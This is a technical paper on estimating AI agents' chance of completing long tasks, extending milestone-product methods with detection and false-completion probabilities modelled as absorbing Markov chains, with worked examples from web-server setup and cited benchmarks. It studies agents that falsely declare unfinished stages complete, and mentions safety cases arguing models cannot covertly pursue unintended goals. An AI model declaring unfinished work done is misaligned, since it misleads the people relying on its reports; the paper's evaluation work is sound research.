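# Detection and False-Completion Probabilities in Chained Stage-Success Models of AI Agents

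## Chained stage estimates and the recognition step they leave out

A chained stage-success model estimates how likely an AI agent is to complete a long task. The agent is a language model plus scaffolding, the software that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it run commands, edit files or browse the web. An evaluator splits the task into ordered stages, measures how often the agent gets through each stage, and multiplies the rates. The method suits tasks that agents rarely complete. It came out of testing for dangerous capabilities, where even a small chance of success can matter.

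Stage success rates measure the state of the world after each stage, such as whether a file exists or a server responds, but not whether the agent knows the stage is finished. An agent working alone has to notice that one stage is finished before it can sensibly start the next, and it can also believe that an unfinished stage is finished. The usual product of stage rates therefore omits two probabilities. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that the agent recognises a finished stage before the run ends. The *false-completion probability*, f, is the chance that the agent declares an unfinished stage finished.

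### Estimating a rare success in stages

The direct method is to run the whole task many times and count the successes. If the true chance of success is p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, which soon becomes impractical for tasks that last hours. Running the whole task also yields little data on its later parts. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated hospital chores of five dependent sub-tasks each. All 15 runs reached the second sub-task, but only four reached the fourth and two the fifth.

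Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind answered this problem in 2024 with the milestone method, which Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, later examined. A milestone is a checkable condition that marks the end of a stage. The method assumes that the agent can solve the task only by reaching every milestone in a fixed order. The chance of solving the task is then

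**P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)**

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone given that the agent has reached the first. The name for this below is the *simple product*.

If two stages each have a success rate of 1/20, the product is 1/400, and an evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success. About 95 of those runs end in the first stage, so only about five provide information about the second. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, about five succeed in each, and the product of the two observed rates has about a tenth of the variance of the estimate from complete runs. Some of that reduction comes from the extra attempts at stage two. But if attempts at both stages take the same effort, 200 stage attempts take as much effort as about 190 complete runs, and the staged estimate would still have about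 a fifth of the variance of the estimate from those runs. Højmark and colleagues use a first-order formula for the variance of a product to show that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate noisier than the direct one for the same number of samples.

The idea is older than language models. Højmark and colleagues relate it to subset simulation, a reliability engineering technique that breaks a rare failure into a series of likelier events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction to estimate how often a model gives extremely severe responses, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a close relative, adaptive multilevel splitting. In these methods, a computer calculates a score and checks whether it has crossed the next threshold, so the sampled process doesn't have to detect the crossing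 itself. By contrast, when an agent is halfway through a task, its next action depends on its own assessment of what it has already done.

### Prepared starts and inability arguments

To measure the second factor, the evaluator needs many runs in which the first stage is already complete. Waiting for the agent to produce them would require the extra runs that the method is meant to avoid, so the evaluator builds a *prepared start*, a state in which all earlier stages are complete. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution for this. Højmark and colleagues drew at random from the model's own successful attempts at the previous stage, and each new trial started with the earlier transcript and the remaining message allowance.

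The choice matters because an agent begins a sub-task with knowledge as well as files. In one HospitalBench chore, a card visible only in the first picture names the forceps that the surgeon wants to keep, and the second sub-task requires the other pair. The software does not resend the picture, so the agent has to write the fact down. Six runs reached that sub-task and three failed it, two of them by taking the forceps named on the card. Jena and colleagues plan to rerun failed sub-tasks on their own and tell the agent the facts carried over from earlier sub-tasks, which would include the fact that those two runs got wrong.

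Evaluators want the product largely for *inability arguments*, which are used in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe inability as the claim that a system cannot do something even without safeguards, and consider it the simplest and best understood kind of argument. The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the skills involved, and shows that the model fails them. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model should still fail after further training on the proxy tasks. Google DeepMind has published a case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing from proxy tasks that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External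 Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the case did not establish its premise that such harm requires stealth at the level of the best humans.

Failed tests do not by themselves show that a model lacks a capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on what a model could do, and current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The argument requires an *upper bound*, a value that the true success probability exceeds only with a small, stated error probability, given the statistical model's assumptions.

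With the simple product, a few attempts per stage can yield a low upper bound on the probability of success. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", with ten attempts from a prepared start at each milestone. All forty attempts failed for both models. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe how these results gave a bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the success of one complete attempt. The Bayesian calculation initially treats every stage success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so ten failures give each stage an expected rate of 1/12. The product of the four expected rates is about 1 in 21,000, and the 97.5% bound is higher to allow for luck. Forty failed *complete* runs, treated in the same way, would give a bound of only about 1 in 12. The difference between the two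 bounds comes entirely from multiplying the stage rates, so the safety claim depends on whether that multiplication is justified.

That bound also applies only to a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse the same forty failures for an agent that keeps trying, and ask how many tries at a milestone it can make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. At the same confidence level, the answer is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and ten if it keeps its progress.

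### Where recognition drops out

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid in itself. *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026) does it for two-armed robots, using complete episodes to compute, for each stage, the share of episodes reaching it that also reached the next. The product of these shares is exactly the overall success rate, because the intermediate counts cancel. The simulator keeps track of the stage, but the shares still reflect the controller's errors about its progress. A controller that keeps grasping for a cube it already holds will do badly at the next stage, which lowers that stage's pass rate.

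When trials begin from prepared starts, the estimates can miss an agent's failures to recognize that a stage is over. The evaluator decides when stage one is over, stops the run, and starts a fresh trial at stage two, usually with an instruction that names the new goal. In a complete run, the agent would have to work out for itself that it was time to move on, and no trial measures that step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the general condition, which they call the transport assumption, but their audit does not test it. The assumption is that success rates measured from prepared starts are at least as high as the agent's rates in the states it reaches by itself, after every possible history.

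How much this hides depends on the milestone. Suppose an agent has to put a club's website on a rented Linux machine. It must repair the site's code until the tests pass, start the web server so that visitors can load the page, and set up a nightly backup. An agent that reads its own screen can hardly miss the first milestone, because the test program prints that every test passed. The second is easier to miss. The usual command for starting a background service prints nothing when it works, and it may also print nothing when the service starts and crashes a second later. To find out which has happened, the agent has to request the page or check the service's status. An evaluator's script can request the page from outside every few seconds and end the trial at the first response, which gives the agent credit for a running server whether or not it would ever have checked.

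Some trial designs include part of the recognition step. Højmark and colleagues told the agent to submit an answer at each milestone and counted a stage as passed only if the submitted answer was right and messages remained. An agent that found the answer but didn't submit it would have failed, so their stage rates already include something like d. But the instructions told the agent when to submit, and a wrong submission ended the trial as a failure, so no agent went on to the next stage wrongly believing it had completed the previous one.

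### Four ways a stage can end

*Attainment* means that the stage's condition is met, whether or not the agent knows it. *Declaration* means that the agent says it considers the stage finished, or shows this by moving on. Each can occur or not, so the web-server stage has four possible outcomes.

| | Agent declares the stage finished | Agent does not declare it |
|---|---|---|
| **Server answers visitors** | *Recognised success*: the agent loads the page, sees it and turns to the backup | *Unrecognised success*: the agent takes the silence for a fault and keeps reinstalling until the run ends |
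| **Server does not answer** | *Mistaken completion*: the agent takes the silence for success and turns to the backup | *Plain failure*: the agent is still editing the configuration when the run ends |

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 trials of this stage and lets the agent decide when to move on. The server ends up running in 60 trials, and the agent recognises this in 48 of them, so d, the share of attained stages that the agent recognises, is 48/60, or 0.8. The server is down in the other 40, and the agent declares it running in ten of those, so f, the share of unattained stages that the agent declares complete, is 10/40, or 0.25. An evaluator who looks only at the server would enter 0.60 into the simple product. However, only 48 of the 100 trials would go on to the backup with a server that the agent knew was working, and another ten would go on without a working server.

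Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, draw nearly the same distinctions for agents in simulated houses. They use "post-attainment drift" for an unrecognised success, such as when an agent turns on a lamp as asked but keeps wandering because it has not registered that the job is done. Their "unsupported commitment" corresponds to mistaken completion, and their "verified success" and "missed execution" correspond to the remaining two cases. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a similar pair of errors for agents that produce answers. A "termination miss" is carrying on after the final answer, and a "premature termination" is stopping before the required conditions hold. *Diagnosing with Insights* examines the agent's output, while Chen and colleagues examine the state of the house, so rates from the two are not interchangeable. Agents do make such errors in practice.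 *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts.

### Recognition, grading and stopping

The end of a stage involves three separate judgements, which a single "pass" can conflate. The agent judges whether it has finished, the grader checks whether the stage's condition holds, and the harness (the software that runs the trial) applies a rule for when to stop. HospitalBench keeps these separate. The agent ends a sub-task by calling a function named done, the grader checks positions and objects in the simulated scene, and the harness caps the number of calls, at 12 for one sub-task and 66 for another.

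When a budget limit stops an agent, its final judgement is unobserved, and counting it as wrong would be an error. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot-controlling agents, hides the grader's verdict from the agent and asks it to call done with a claim of success or failure. In one of three configurations, only 54 of 75 attempts ended that way. Chen and colleagues score an episode stopped by the budget as a failure whatever the state of the house, but they separately record that the agent made no report, which an evaluator needs to know to estimate d. The budget also affects d directly, because d is the chance of recognition *before the run ends*. An agent that would have checked the server on its thirtieth command cannot do so under a limit of 25.

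Grading rules also differ. In DuoBench the stage number never falls, so a robot that lifts a cube and then drops it keeps its credit for the lift. Chen and colleagues grade the state of the world at the end of the episode. If an agent switched a lamp on and then off again, the lamp stage would count as attained under the first rule but not under the second, so the same transcript would give a different d.

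### Absorbing Markov chains

Absorbing Markov chains are the standard tool for modeling processes that move between states and eventually stop permanently. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next move depends only on the present state. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines an absorbing state as one that the process cannot leave. A chain is absorbing if it has at least one such state and can reach one from every state. The other states are called *transient*.

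Here is a small chain for the web-server stage. The agent is either working on the configuration or dealing with an error message, and the stage ends when the server is running or the agent abandons the attempt. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| From | Working | Error | Running | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Error** | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
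| **Running** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Abandoned** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix Q holds the moves among transient states. Its rows are (0, 0.5) and (0.4, 0). The matrix R holds the moves from transient to absorbing states, with rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0, 0.6). The powers of Q describe longer wanderings: an entry of Q² is the chance of being in a given transient state after two steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives the *fundamental matrix*

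**N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹**

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one transient state from a given start, counting the start itself. Every visit offers a chance to leave through R, so the matrix product NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

For the two transient states, I − Q has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1), and its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Swapping the diagonal entries, changing the signs of the other two and dividing everything by the determinant gives the inverse, N, with rows (1.25, 0.625) and (0.5, 1.25). On average, an agent that starts in the working state visits it 1.25 times and meets 0.625 errors. Its chance of getting the server running is 1.25 × 0.4 + 0.625 × 0 = 0.5. From the error state, the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.25 × 0 = 0.2.

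The first result is easy to check without matrices. The agent succeeds directly with probability 0.4, and a detour through an error and back has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The agent can take any number of detours before succeeding, so its total probability of success is 0.4 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell developed this framework, and engineers later applied it to software reliability. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits such chains to recorded runs of language-model agents by grouping similar steps into states and counting the moves between them. It also tests whether the present state is enough to predict the next one. It may not be, because an agent that has met the same error five times may behave differently from one meeting it for the first time. Like the small chain above, its chains end in either success or fatal failure. In the small chain,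 however, "running" is an absorbing state only because something outside the agent halts the trial when the server answers. Without that halt, an agent that had not noticed the server was working would continue and might reinstall it. To include recognition, the chain has to treat "running" as a transient state with exits to other states.

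## Modelling a single stage with four outcomes

Once we model the running server as a transient state, the web-server stage can end in any of the four outcomes, and the matrix method gives the probability of each.

### The step-by-step chain

A step is one command from the agent and the resulting output. Until the stage ends, the agent is in one of two transient states. In the *working* state, the server does not answer visitors. In the *attained* state, the server answers them, but the agent has not yet recognised this.

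From the working state, a step can go four ways:

- With probability a, the server starts to answer and the agent enters the attained state.
- With probability m, the agent wrongly declares the server running.
- With probability g, the agent gives up or the run ends.
- Otherwise the agent keeps working.

The attained state also has four continuations:

- With probability r, the agent recognises the success, for instance by loading the page.
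- With probability u, the agent undoes it, for instance by reinstalling the server, and is back at work.
- With probability h, the run ends first, usually because the budget has run out.
- Otherwise the agent carries on without noticing.

| From | Working | Attained | Recognised success | Unrecognised success | Mistaken completion | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working** | 1 − a − m − g | a | 0 | 0 | m | g |
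| **Attained** | u | 1 − r − u − h | r | h | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers are the matrix Q and the last four are R. Subtracting Q from the identity matrix leaves the rows (a + m + g, −a) and (−u, r + u + h), whose determinant is

**D = (a + m + g)(r + u + h) − au**

The fundamental matrix N then has the rows (r + u + h, a)/D and (u, a + m + g)/D. The stage begins in the working state, so the first row of N, multiplied by R, gives the four outcome probabilities. For recognised success the result is

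**P(recognised success) = ar / [(a + m + g)(r + u + h) − au]**

In this example, a = 0.10, m = 0.03, g = 0.02, r = 0.30, u = 0.05 and h = 0.05. Here h is higher than g because an agent that has attained the stage has already spent part of its budget. These values give D = 0.15 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.055.

| Outcome | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised success | ar/D | 0.545 |
| Unrecognised success | ah/D | 0.091 |
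| Mistaken completion | m(r + u + h)/D | 0.218 |
| Plain failure | g(r + u + h)/D | 0.145 |

On average, 55 runs produce 30 recognised successes, 5 unrecognised successes, 12 mistaken completions and 8 plain failures. The first figure is easy to check by hand. An agent leaving the working state enters the attained state with probability 2/3. From there it recognises the success with probability 0.75 and returns to the working state with probability 0.125. One pass therefore ends in recognised success with probability 0.5 and returns to the working state with probability 1/12. The overall probability of recognised success is 0.5/(1 − 1/12) = 0.545, or 30 in 55.

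### Reading d and f off the chain

The chance that the agent ever attains the stage is a/(a + m + g), or 0.667. An evaluator whose script halts the trial at the server's first response would record this number. The detection probability, the chance of reaching recognised success from the attained state, is r(a + m + g)/D, or 0.818. Multiplying the two gives 0.545 again.

The attainment rate and d both depend on the grading rule. In about 3% of runs, the agent attains the stage, then undoes it and never attains it again. If the grader checks only the final state of the server, these runs don't count as attained, so the attainment rate is 0.545 + 0.091 = 0.636 and d is 0.545/0.636 = 0.857. Under either rule, the attainment rate times d is 0.545. Multiplying the attainment rate from one rule by d from the other gives the wrong result, 0.667 × 0.857 = 0.571.

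The false-completion probability is m/(m + g), or 0.6, under both rules. It is much higher than the per-step value of 0.03 because a run that never attains the stage has many steps in which to make a mistaken declaration, and can end only in that or a plain failure.

If the agent never undoes its own work, d reduces to r/(r + h), the probability that it notices its success before the budget runs out. With u above zero, d also depends on how well the agent can rebuild what it broke. Doubling m to 0.06 therefore lowers d slightly, from 0.818 to 0.806, although the agent is no worse at recognising a running server. Slowing recognition by halving r to 0.15 cuts recognised success to 0.462 and raises mistaken completion from 0.218 to 0.231, because the agent breaks more working servers and has to start again.

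### Which states absorb

Attainment stays transient, and so should an attempt that the agent rejects, as long as the agent has budget for another.

The four outcomes are absorbing states because each one ends the agent's work on the stage. After a mistaken completion or a recognised success, however, the agent continues the task and may need to return to the stage. It may discover a mistaken completion when a later stage fails, or break a working server while setting up the backup. The chain for the whole task has to allow for these returns. In the one-stage chain, the evaluator records how the agent left the stage.

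If m, g and h are all zero, the chain has no bad exits and the formula for recognised success gives exactly 1, however small a and r are. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of this kind for a language model that works with a formal verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The model must pass four stages, from writing code to a final proof. At each step it advances with probability δ or retries, so the expected number of steps is 4/δ. "Verified" is the only absorbing state. All of the more than 90,000 trials reached it, but they were simulations of the chain itself, so no other ending was possible. A chain meant to estimate an agent's chance of success needs absorbing states for failure.

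The constant h is also a simplification, because real harnesses usually stop a run after a fixed number of steps. Setting h to zero and raising the matrix Q to the power T models a fixed limit of T steps. The first row of the resulting matrix gives the share of runs still working at the limit, which count as plain failures, and the share still in the attained state, which count as unrecognised successes. With the other example values unchanged, the results are as follows.

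| Step limit | Recognised success | Unrecognised success | Mistaken completion | Plain failure | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.389 | 0.100 | 0.166 | 0.344 | 0.73 |
| **20** | 0.569 | 0.027 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.89 |

The agent's per-step detection probability is the same in both rows, so d rises only because the budget is larger. Mistaken completions also rise, because the agent has more time to make them.

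### Retrying whole attempts

Some agents work in larger units, writing a complete configuration, testing it, and starting again if the test seems to fail. A coarser model with three probabilities per attempt is enough for these agents. An attempt succeeds with probability s. The agent accepts a successful attempt with probability d and a failed one with probability f, and after any rejection it discards the work and tries again. Because d and f apply to a single attempt, the chance of a mistaken completion over a whole run can be much higher than f.

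One attempt ends in recognised success with probability sd and in mistaken completion with probability (1 − s)f. If the agent can retry without limit, it eventually accepts something, and the chance that what it accepts is correct is

**sd / [sd + (1 − s)f]**

With s = 0.2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds and the agent detects the success is 0.16. Unlimited retries raise the probability of completing the stage correctly to only 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08) = 0.667. In the remaining third of runs, the agent moves on without a working server. This happens so often, even though the agent accepts only one failed attempt in ten, because failed attempts are four times as common as successful ones and the agent may wrongly accept any of them.

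Two papers from 2026 derive this result for language models that check their own intermediate work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) starts from the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted and the probability that it is both wrong and accepted. The share of accepted attempts that are wrong is the second probability divided by the sum of the two, and the mean number of attempts is one divided by that sum. In the example the sum is 0.24, so the agent needs 4.2 attempts on average.

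Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, study a procedure that keeps the first accepted result and abandons the task after a fixed number of rejections. They prove that a larger retry limit makes abandonment rarer but leaves the error rate among accepted results unchanged. With the example values, raising the limit from five attempts to ten increases the success probability from 0.498 to 0.624, while the share of accepted results that are correct stays at two thirds.

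With a limit of five attempts, the agent rejects every attempt in 25% of runs. If it then stops, those runs are not mistaken completions. If it instead keeps the last attempt and moves on, the formula Zhao and colleagues give for this policy implies that 24% of all runs go forward with a broken server as a result, and about 1% with a working one.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how accurate acceptance must be in a long chain of steps. If wrong acceptances are not repaired later, guaranteeing a 90% chance of getting ten steps right requires that fewer than 1.05% of the accepted results at each step be wrong. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.8, f would have to be below about 0.002. At f = 0.1, no number of retries brings the share of wrong results close to that limit.

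### When missed successes cost only time

If f is zero, every accepted attempt is correct, and unlimited retries succeed with probability 1 for any d above zero. A lower d only adds time, because the mean number of attempts is 1/(sd), which is 6.25 for d = 0.8 and 12.5 for d = 0.4. If f is above zero, the probability of success stays below 1 however many retries are allowed.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, states the first half of this as a general rule: when a system retries until something passes, rejected correct answers cost throughput but not precision. That holds only if f is zero. The odds that an accepted attempt is correct are

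**[s/(1 − s)] × (d/f)**

so d matters as much as f does. Han's own formula for verifiers that sometimes reject correct answers has the same dependence. The reason is that a missed success sends the agent back for another attempt, which it may wrongly accept. The effect is small when f is small. At f = 0.01, halving d from 0.8 to 0.4 nearly doubles the mean number of attempts, from 6.0 to 11.4, but lowers the ceiling only from 0.952 to 0.909. At f = 0.1 the same change lowers the ceiling from 0.667 to 0.5, exactly as doubling f would.

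The loss comes from discarding good work. In the step-by-step chain, a running server keeps running unless the agent breaks it, so the agent can still notice it later. If the agent has unlimited steps and never gives up, g and h are zero, and the chance of recognised success is ar/[ar + m(r + u)], or 0.741 with the example values. If the agent also never undoes its work, r drops out and the chance becomes a/(a + m), or 0.769. Missed successes then only delay recognised success, though the agent can still make mistaken completions. An evaluator choosing between the two models therefore needs to check what agents do after missing a success.

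Both models assume that the probabilities stay the same from one attempt or step to the next, which can be far from true. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 family answered 14% of one set of base-7 multiplication problems correctly at the first attempt and solved 84% within 32 attempts. If every problem had had the same 14% chance, 32 independent attempts would have solved over 99%. Some problems were evidently much harder for the model than others, and retries helped little with those. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between the states of a calculation.

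### Repeated checks

An agent can lower f by checking each attempt several times and accepting it only if every check passes. If the checks err independently, t checks replace d with dᵗ and f with fᵗ. Zhao and colleagues show that each check multiplies the odds of a wrong acceptance by f/d, so checking again helps only if f is smaller than d. The agent also rejects more good attempts and has to make more attempts overall. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on modular arithmetic, one yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra used 0.874 times as many tokens as solving a step.

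Checks by the same agent are rarely independent. An agent that reads "service enabled" in a log and concludes that the server is running will probably make the same mistake when it checks again. Han models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of passing a check. Some errors are easy to catch and others nearly always pass, so the errors that pass the first few checks are mostly the kind that will pass the next one.

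Two checks per failed attempt are enough to estimate the correlation. Suppose the agent passes a broken server in 10% of single checks. If the checks were independent, it would pass the same broken server twice in 1% of cases. If it actually does so in 4%, the correlation between the two verdicts is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.10 × 0.90), or one third. The next table again uses s = 0.2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, with independent checks on working servers. The last column gives the results of Han's formula when the pass probabilities of broken servers follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes.

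| Checks per attempt | Mean attempts, independent checks | Ceiling, independent checks | Ceiling, correlation of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4.2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| **2** | 7.4 | 0.941 | 0.800 |
| **3** | 9.7 | 0.992 | 0.853 |

The ceiling soon approaches 1 if the checks are independent, but if they are correlated it peaks at about 0.90 after seven or eight checks and then falls. It falls because each further check rejects a fifth of the remaining working servers but less than a fifth of the remaining broken ones.

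The error from assuming independence can be much larger. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are correct before checking, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer but passes a wrong one 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between checks of the same wrong answer. After five checks, the independent formula predicts that 0.24% of surviving answers are wrong, but the correlated model gives 4.7%, about 20 times as many. After ten checks the gap is about 3,000-fold. If some errors pass every check, the share of accepted attempts that are correct has a ceiling, even without false rejections. For example, if 5% of failed attempts always look finished to the agent and s = 0.2, that share is at most 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%.

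Han's tests use simulated data, so they confirm the mathematics but do not measure any agent's correlation. The tests also show that such blind spots are hard to measure. With five checks per error, errors that always passed looked almost the same as errors that passed 97% of the time, and separating them took 50 checks. Han recommends using a different source of evidence rather than adding more checks of the same kind. For the web server, that could mean requesting the page from another machine instead of reading the log again.

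The same problem affects r in the step-by-step chain. Suppose half the runs have r = 0.60 because the agent habitually loads the page, and the other half have r = 0 because it never does. The average is still 0.30, but recognised success is 0.60 in the first group and zero in the second, or 0.30 overall instead of 0.545. Averaging r across runs can therefore make the chain far too optimistic, and anyone fitting the step probabilities to transcripts should check whether the misses cluster in particular runs.

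### Inspection errors and error recovery

Factory engineers have long used chains like this. In a University of Iowa teaching example, the machines and inspections are transient states, and a part moves between them until it reaches one of two absorbing states, shipping or scrap. *Imperfect Inspection in a Multistage Production Process* allows for inspection errors and tracks the numbers of good and defective units together from stage to stage.

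*Optimal Process Adjustment under Inspection Errors Considering the Cycle Time of Production* (Fallah Nezhad, Ayeen and colleagues, 2019) models a two-stage production line with inspection errors as an absorbing chain. An inspector may reject a good item, which resembles a missed success, or accept a bad one, which resembles a mistaken completion. The first version of the model counts every accepted item as a sale. With wrong rejections at 0.05, increasing the rate of wrong acceptances from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the calculated profit from 698.5 to 702.6. The second version adds a separate absorbing state for bad items that reach the market, with a penalty of 50 each, and the same change lowers profit from 694.9 to 694.2. An evaluator who counts every declaration as a success makes the same mistake as the first version. The second version still misses some errors, because it does not distinguish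 bad items that pass the first inspection from good ones when they enter the second stage.

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in operating a plant, and it also accounts for whether those errors are discovered. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) represents each procedure as a tree that branches wherever an operator can act rightly or wrongly. A "recovery factor" is anything that may lead someone to notice and correct an error. The analyst multiplies the probability of the error by the probability that recovery fails.

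In Bell and Swain's example, operators responding to a coolant leak must act when a water tank runs low, and the probability that they forget is 0.0102. An alarm also sounds, which they miss with probability 0.05, so the chance that they forget and also miss the alarm is about 0.0005. The alarm raises the success probability of the whole procedure from 0.918 to 0.927. Bell and Swain advise analysts to leave such recovery out of the first pass, because omitting it can only overstate the chance of failure.

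Bell and Swain also allow for correlated checks. In their example, an operator under stress omits a step with probability 0.02. An independent second operator with the same error rate would reduce this to 0.0004. But they judge that a colleague busy on the telephone would rely on the first operator and catch only about half of the errors, which gives a probability of 0.0102.

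## Joining stages into an end-to-end estimate

The one-stage chain stops at four outcomes, but in a complete run the agent continues after most of them. To join stages, the evaluator replaces each stopping point with a transition to the agent's next state.

### The combined matrix

Each stage keeps its working state (W) and attained state (A), with the same step probabilities as before. The joined chain adds a *contaminated* state (C), in which the agent has wrongly declared the stage finished and is working on a later one. At each step in C, the agent discovers the mistake and goes back with probability e, or loses the run with probability b. The rows for the first stage are as follows.

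| From | W₁ | A₁ | C₁ | W₂ | Run lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W₁**, working on stage 1 | 1 − a − m − g | a | m | 0 | g |
| **A₁**, stage 1 attained but not recognised | u | 1 − r − u − h | 0 | r | h |
| **C₁**, on a later stage with stage 1 unfinished | e | 0 | 1 − e − b | 0 | b |

The rows for the second stage repeat the pattern with W₃ in place of W₂, and so on. Recognition (r) now leads into the next stage instead of ending the chain. Only the entry e leads back to an earlier stage. If e is zero, the agent can only stay in a stage, move forward or lose the run, so the chance of recognising success in every stage is the product of the one-stage chances.

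Agents do other things after a mistake or a missed success, and each needs its own arrow.

| What happens | Arrow in the combined matrix |
|---|---|
| A mistaken completion ends the run, for instance because the agent submits its final answer | W₁ to run lost |
| The agent carries a mistaken completion forward and never notices | W₁ to C₁, then C₁ to run lost |
| The agent discovers a mistaken completion and goes back | W₁ to C₁, then C₁ to W₁ |
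| A mistaken completion is harmless because the task did not need the stage | W₁ to W₂ |
| After an unrecognised success, the agent stalls until the run ends | A₁ to run lost |
| The agent redoes the work and the result still holds | A₁ to itself |
| The agent damages the result | A₁ to W₁, or to run lost if it cannot rebuild |
| The agent drifts into the next stage without deciding that this one is finished | A₁ to W₂ |

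In the website task, an agent might declare that all tests pass when one still fails. The mistake is harmless if that test covers a page the club no longer uses, but in that case the evaluator chose a milestone the task did not require. In contrast, an agent that cannot tell whether its server works may drift forward, putting the problem aside and setting up the backup. If the server was running all along, the agent loses nothing by failing to notice.

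The first arrow matters more as tasks grow. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on business tasks of increasing size. Among the submitted final answers that failed, 54.0% of those for the largest tasks left more than three quarters of the local goals undone and over half of the allowed tool calls unused, compared with 2.4% for the smallest tasks. Some of these agents may have given up knowing that work remained, which would make their runs plain failures rather than false completions, but the run ended in either case.

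Stalling is common in some models. InternVL3.5-38B, which Chen and colleagues tested in simulated houses, reached the goal in 399 episodes but made no report in 201 of them, usually continuing to navigate instead.

### Repairing a mistaken completion

Let T be the one-stage probability of recognised success and M the probability of mistaken completion. In the running example, T is 0.545 and M is 0.218. The *return probability*, c, is the chance that the agent later discovers a mistaken completion and goes back to repair it. In the matrix above, c is e/(e + b).

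In the simplest case with repair, the returning agent resumes work in W₁ as if it had never left. It then has the same chance of success as at the start. Call that chance P. The agent either succeeds on the first pass, with probability T, or makes a mistaken completion and returns, with probability Mc, and then succeeds with probability P. So P = T + McP, which gives

**P(recognised success, with repair) = T / (1 − Mc)**

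The matrix method gives the same answer. If the two transient states are the stage and its mistaken completion, I − Q has rows (1, −M) and (−c, 1) and determinant 1 − Mc.

In the running example, recognised success rises from 0.545 at c = 0 to 0.698 at c = 1. Even when repair is certain, 18.6% of runs still end in plain failure and 11.6% in unrecognised success. The agent averages 0.28 returns per run.

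Two more arrows fit into the same formula. If a share n of mistaken completions is harmless, and the agent drifts into the next stage after a share v of its unrecognised successes, the chance of reaching the next stage with this one properly done or not needed is

**(T + vU + nM) / (1 − Mc)**

where U is the one-stage probability of unrecognised success, 0.091, and n + c is at most 1. Setting v to 1 and both n and c to 0 leaves T + U, the attainment rate when the grader checks the stage at its end. The simple product with that grading rule is thus a special case of the joined chain. It assumes that an agent always moves on from a finished stage, whether or not it has noticed, and never recovers from a mistaken completion.

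### How often agents go back

Repair requires the agent to notice that something is wrong, trace it to the right stage, and fix it. The chance that it does all three is c.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop computers and located the decisive error in each. They then replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the error and let the same agent continue. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 29% of runs when it resumed immediately after the error and in 19% when it resumed 15 steps later. None of the six agents recovered any run after 25 steps. The software showed the agents only their 20 latest screenshots, so by that point the error was out of view. Treating c as constant therefore overstates how often agents repair mistakes that surface late.

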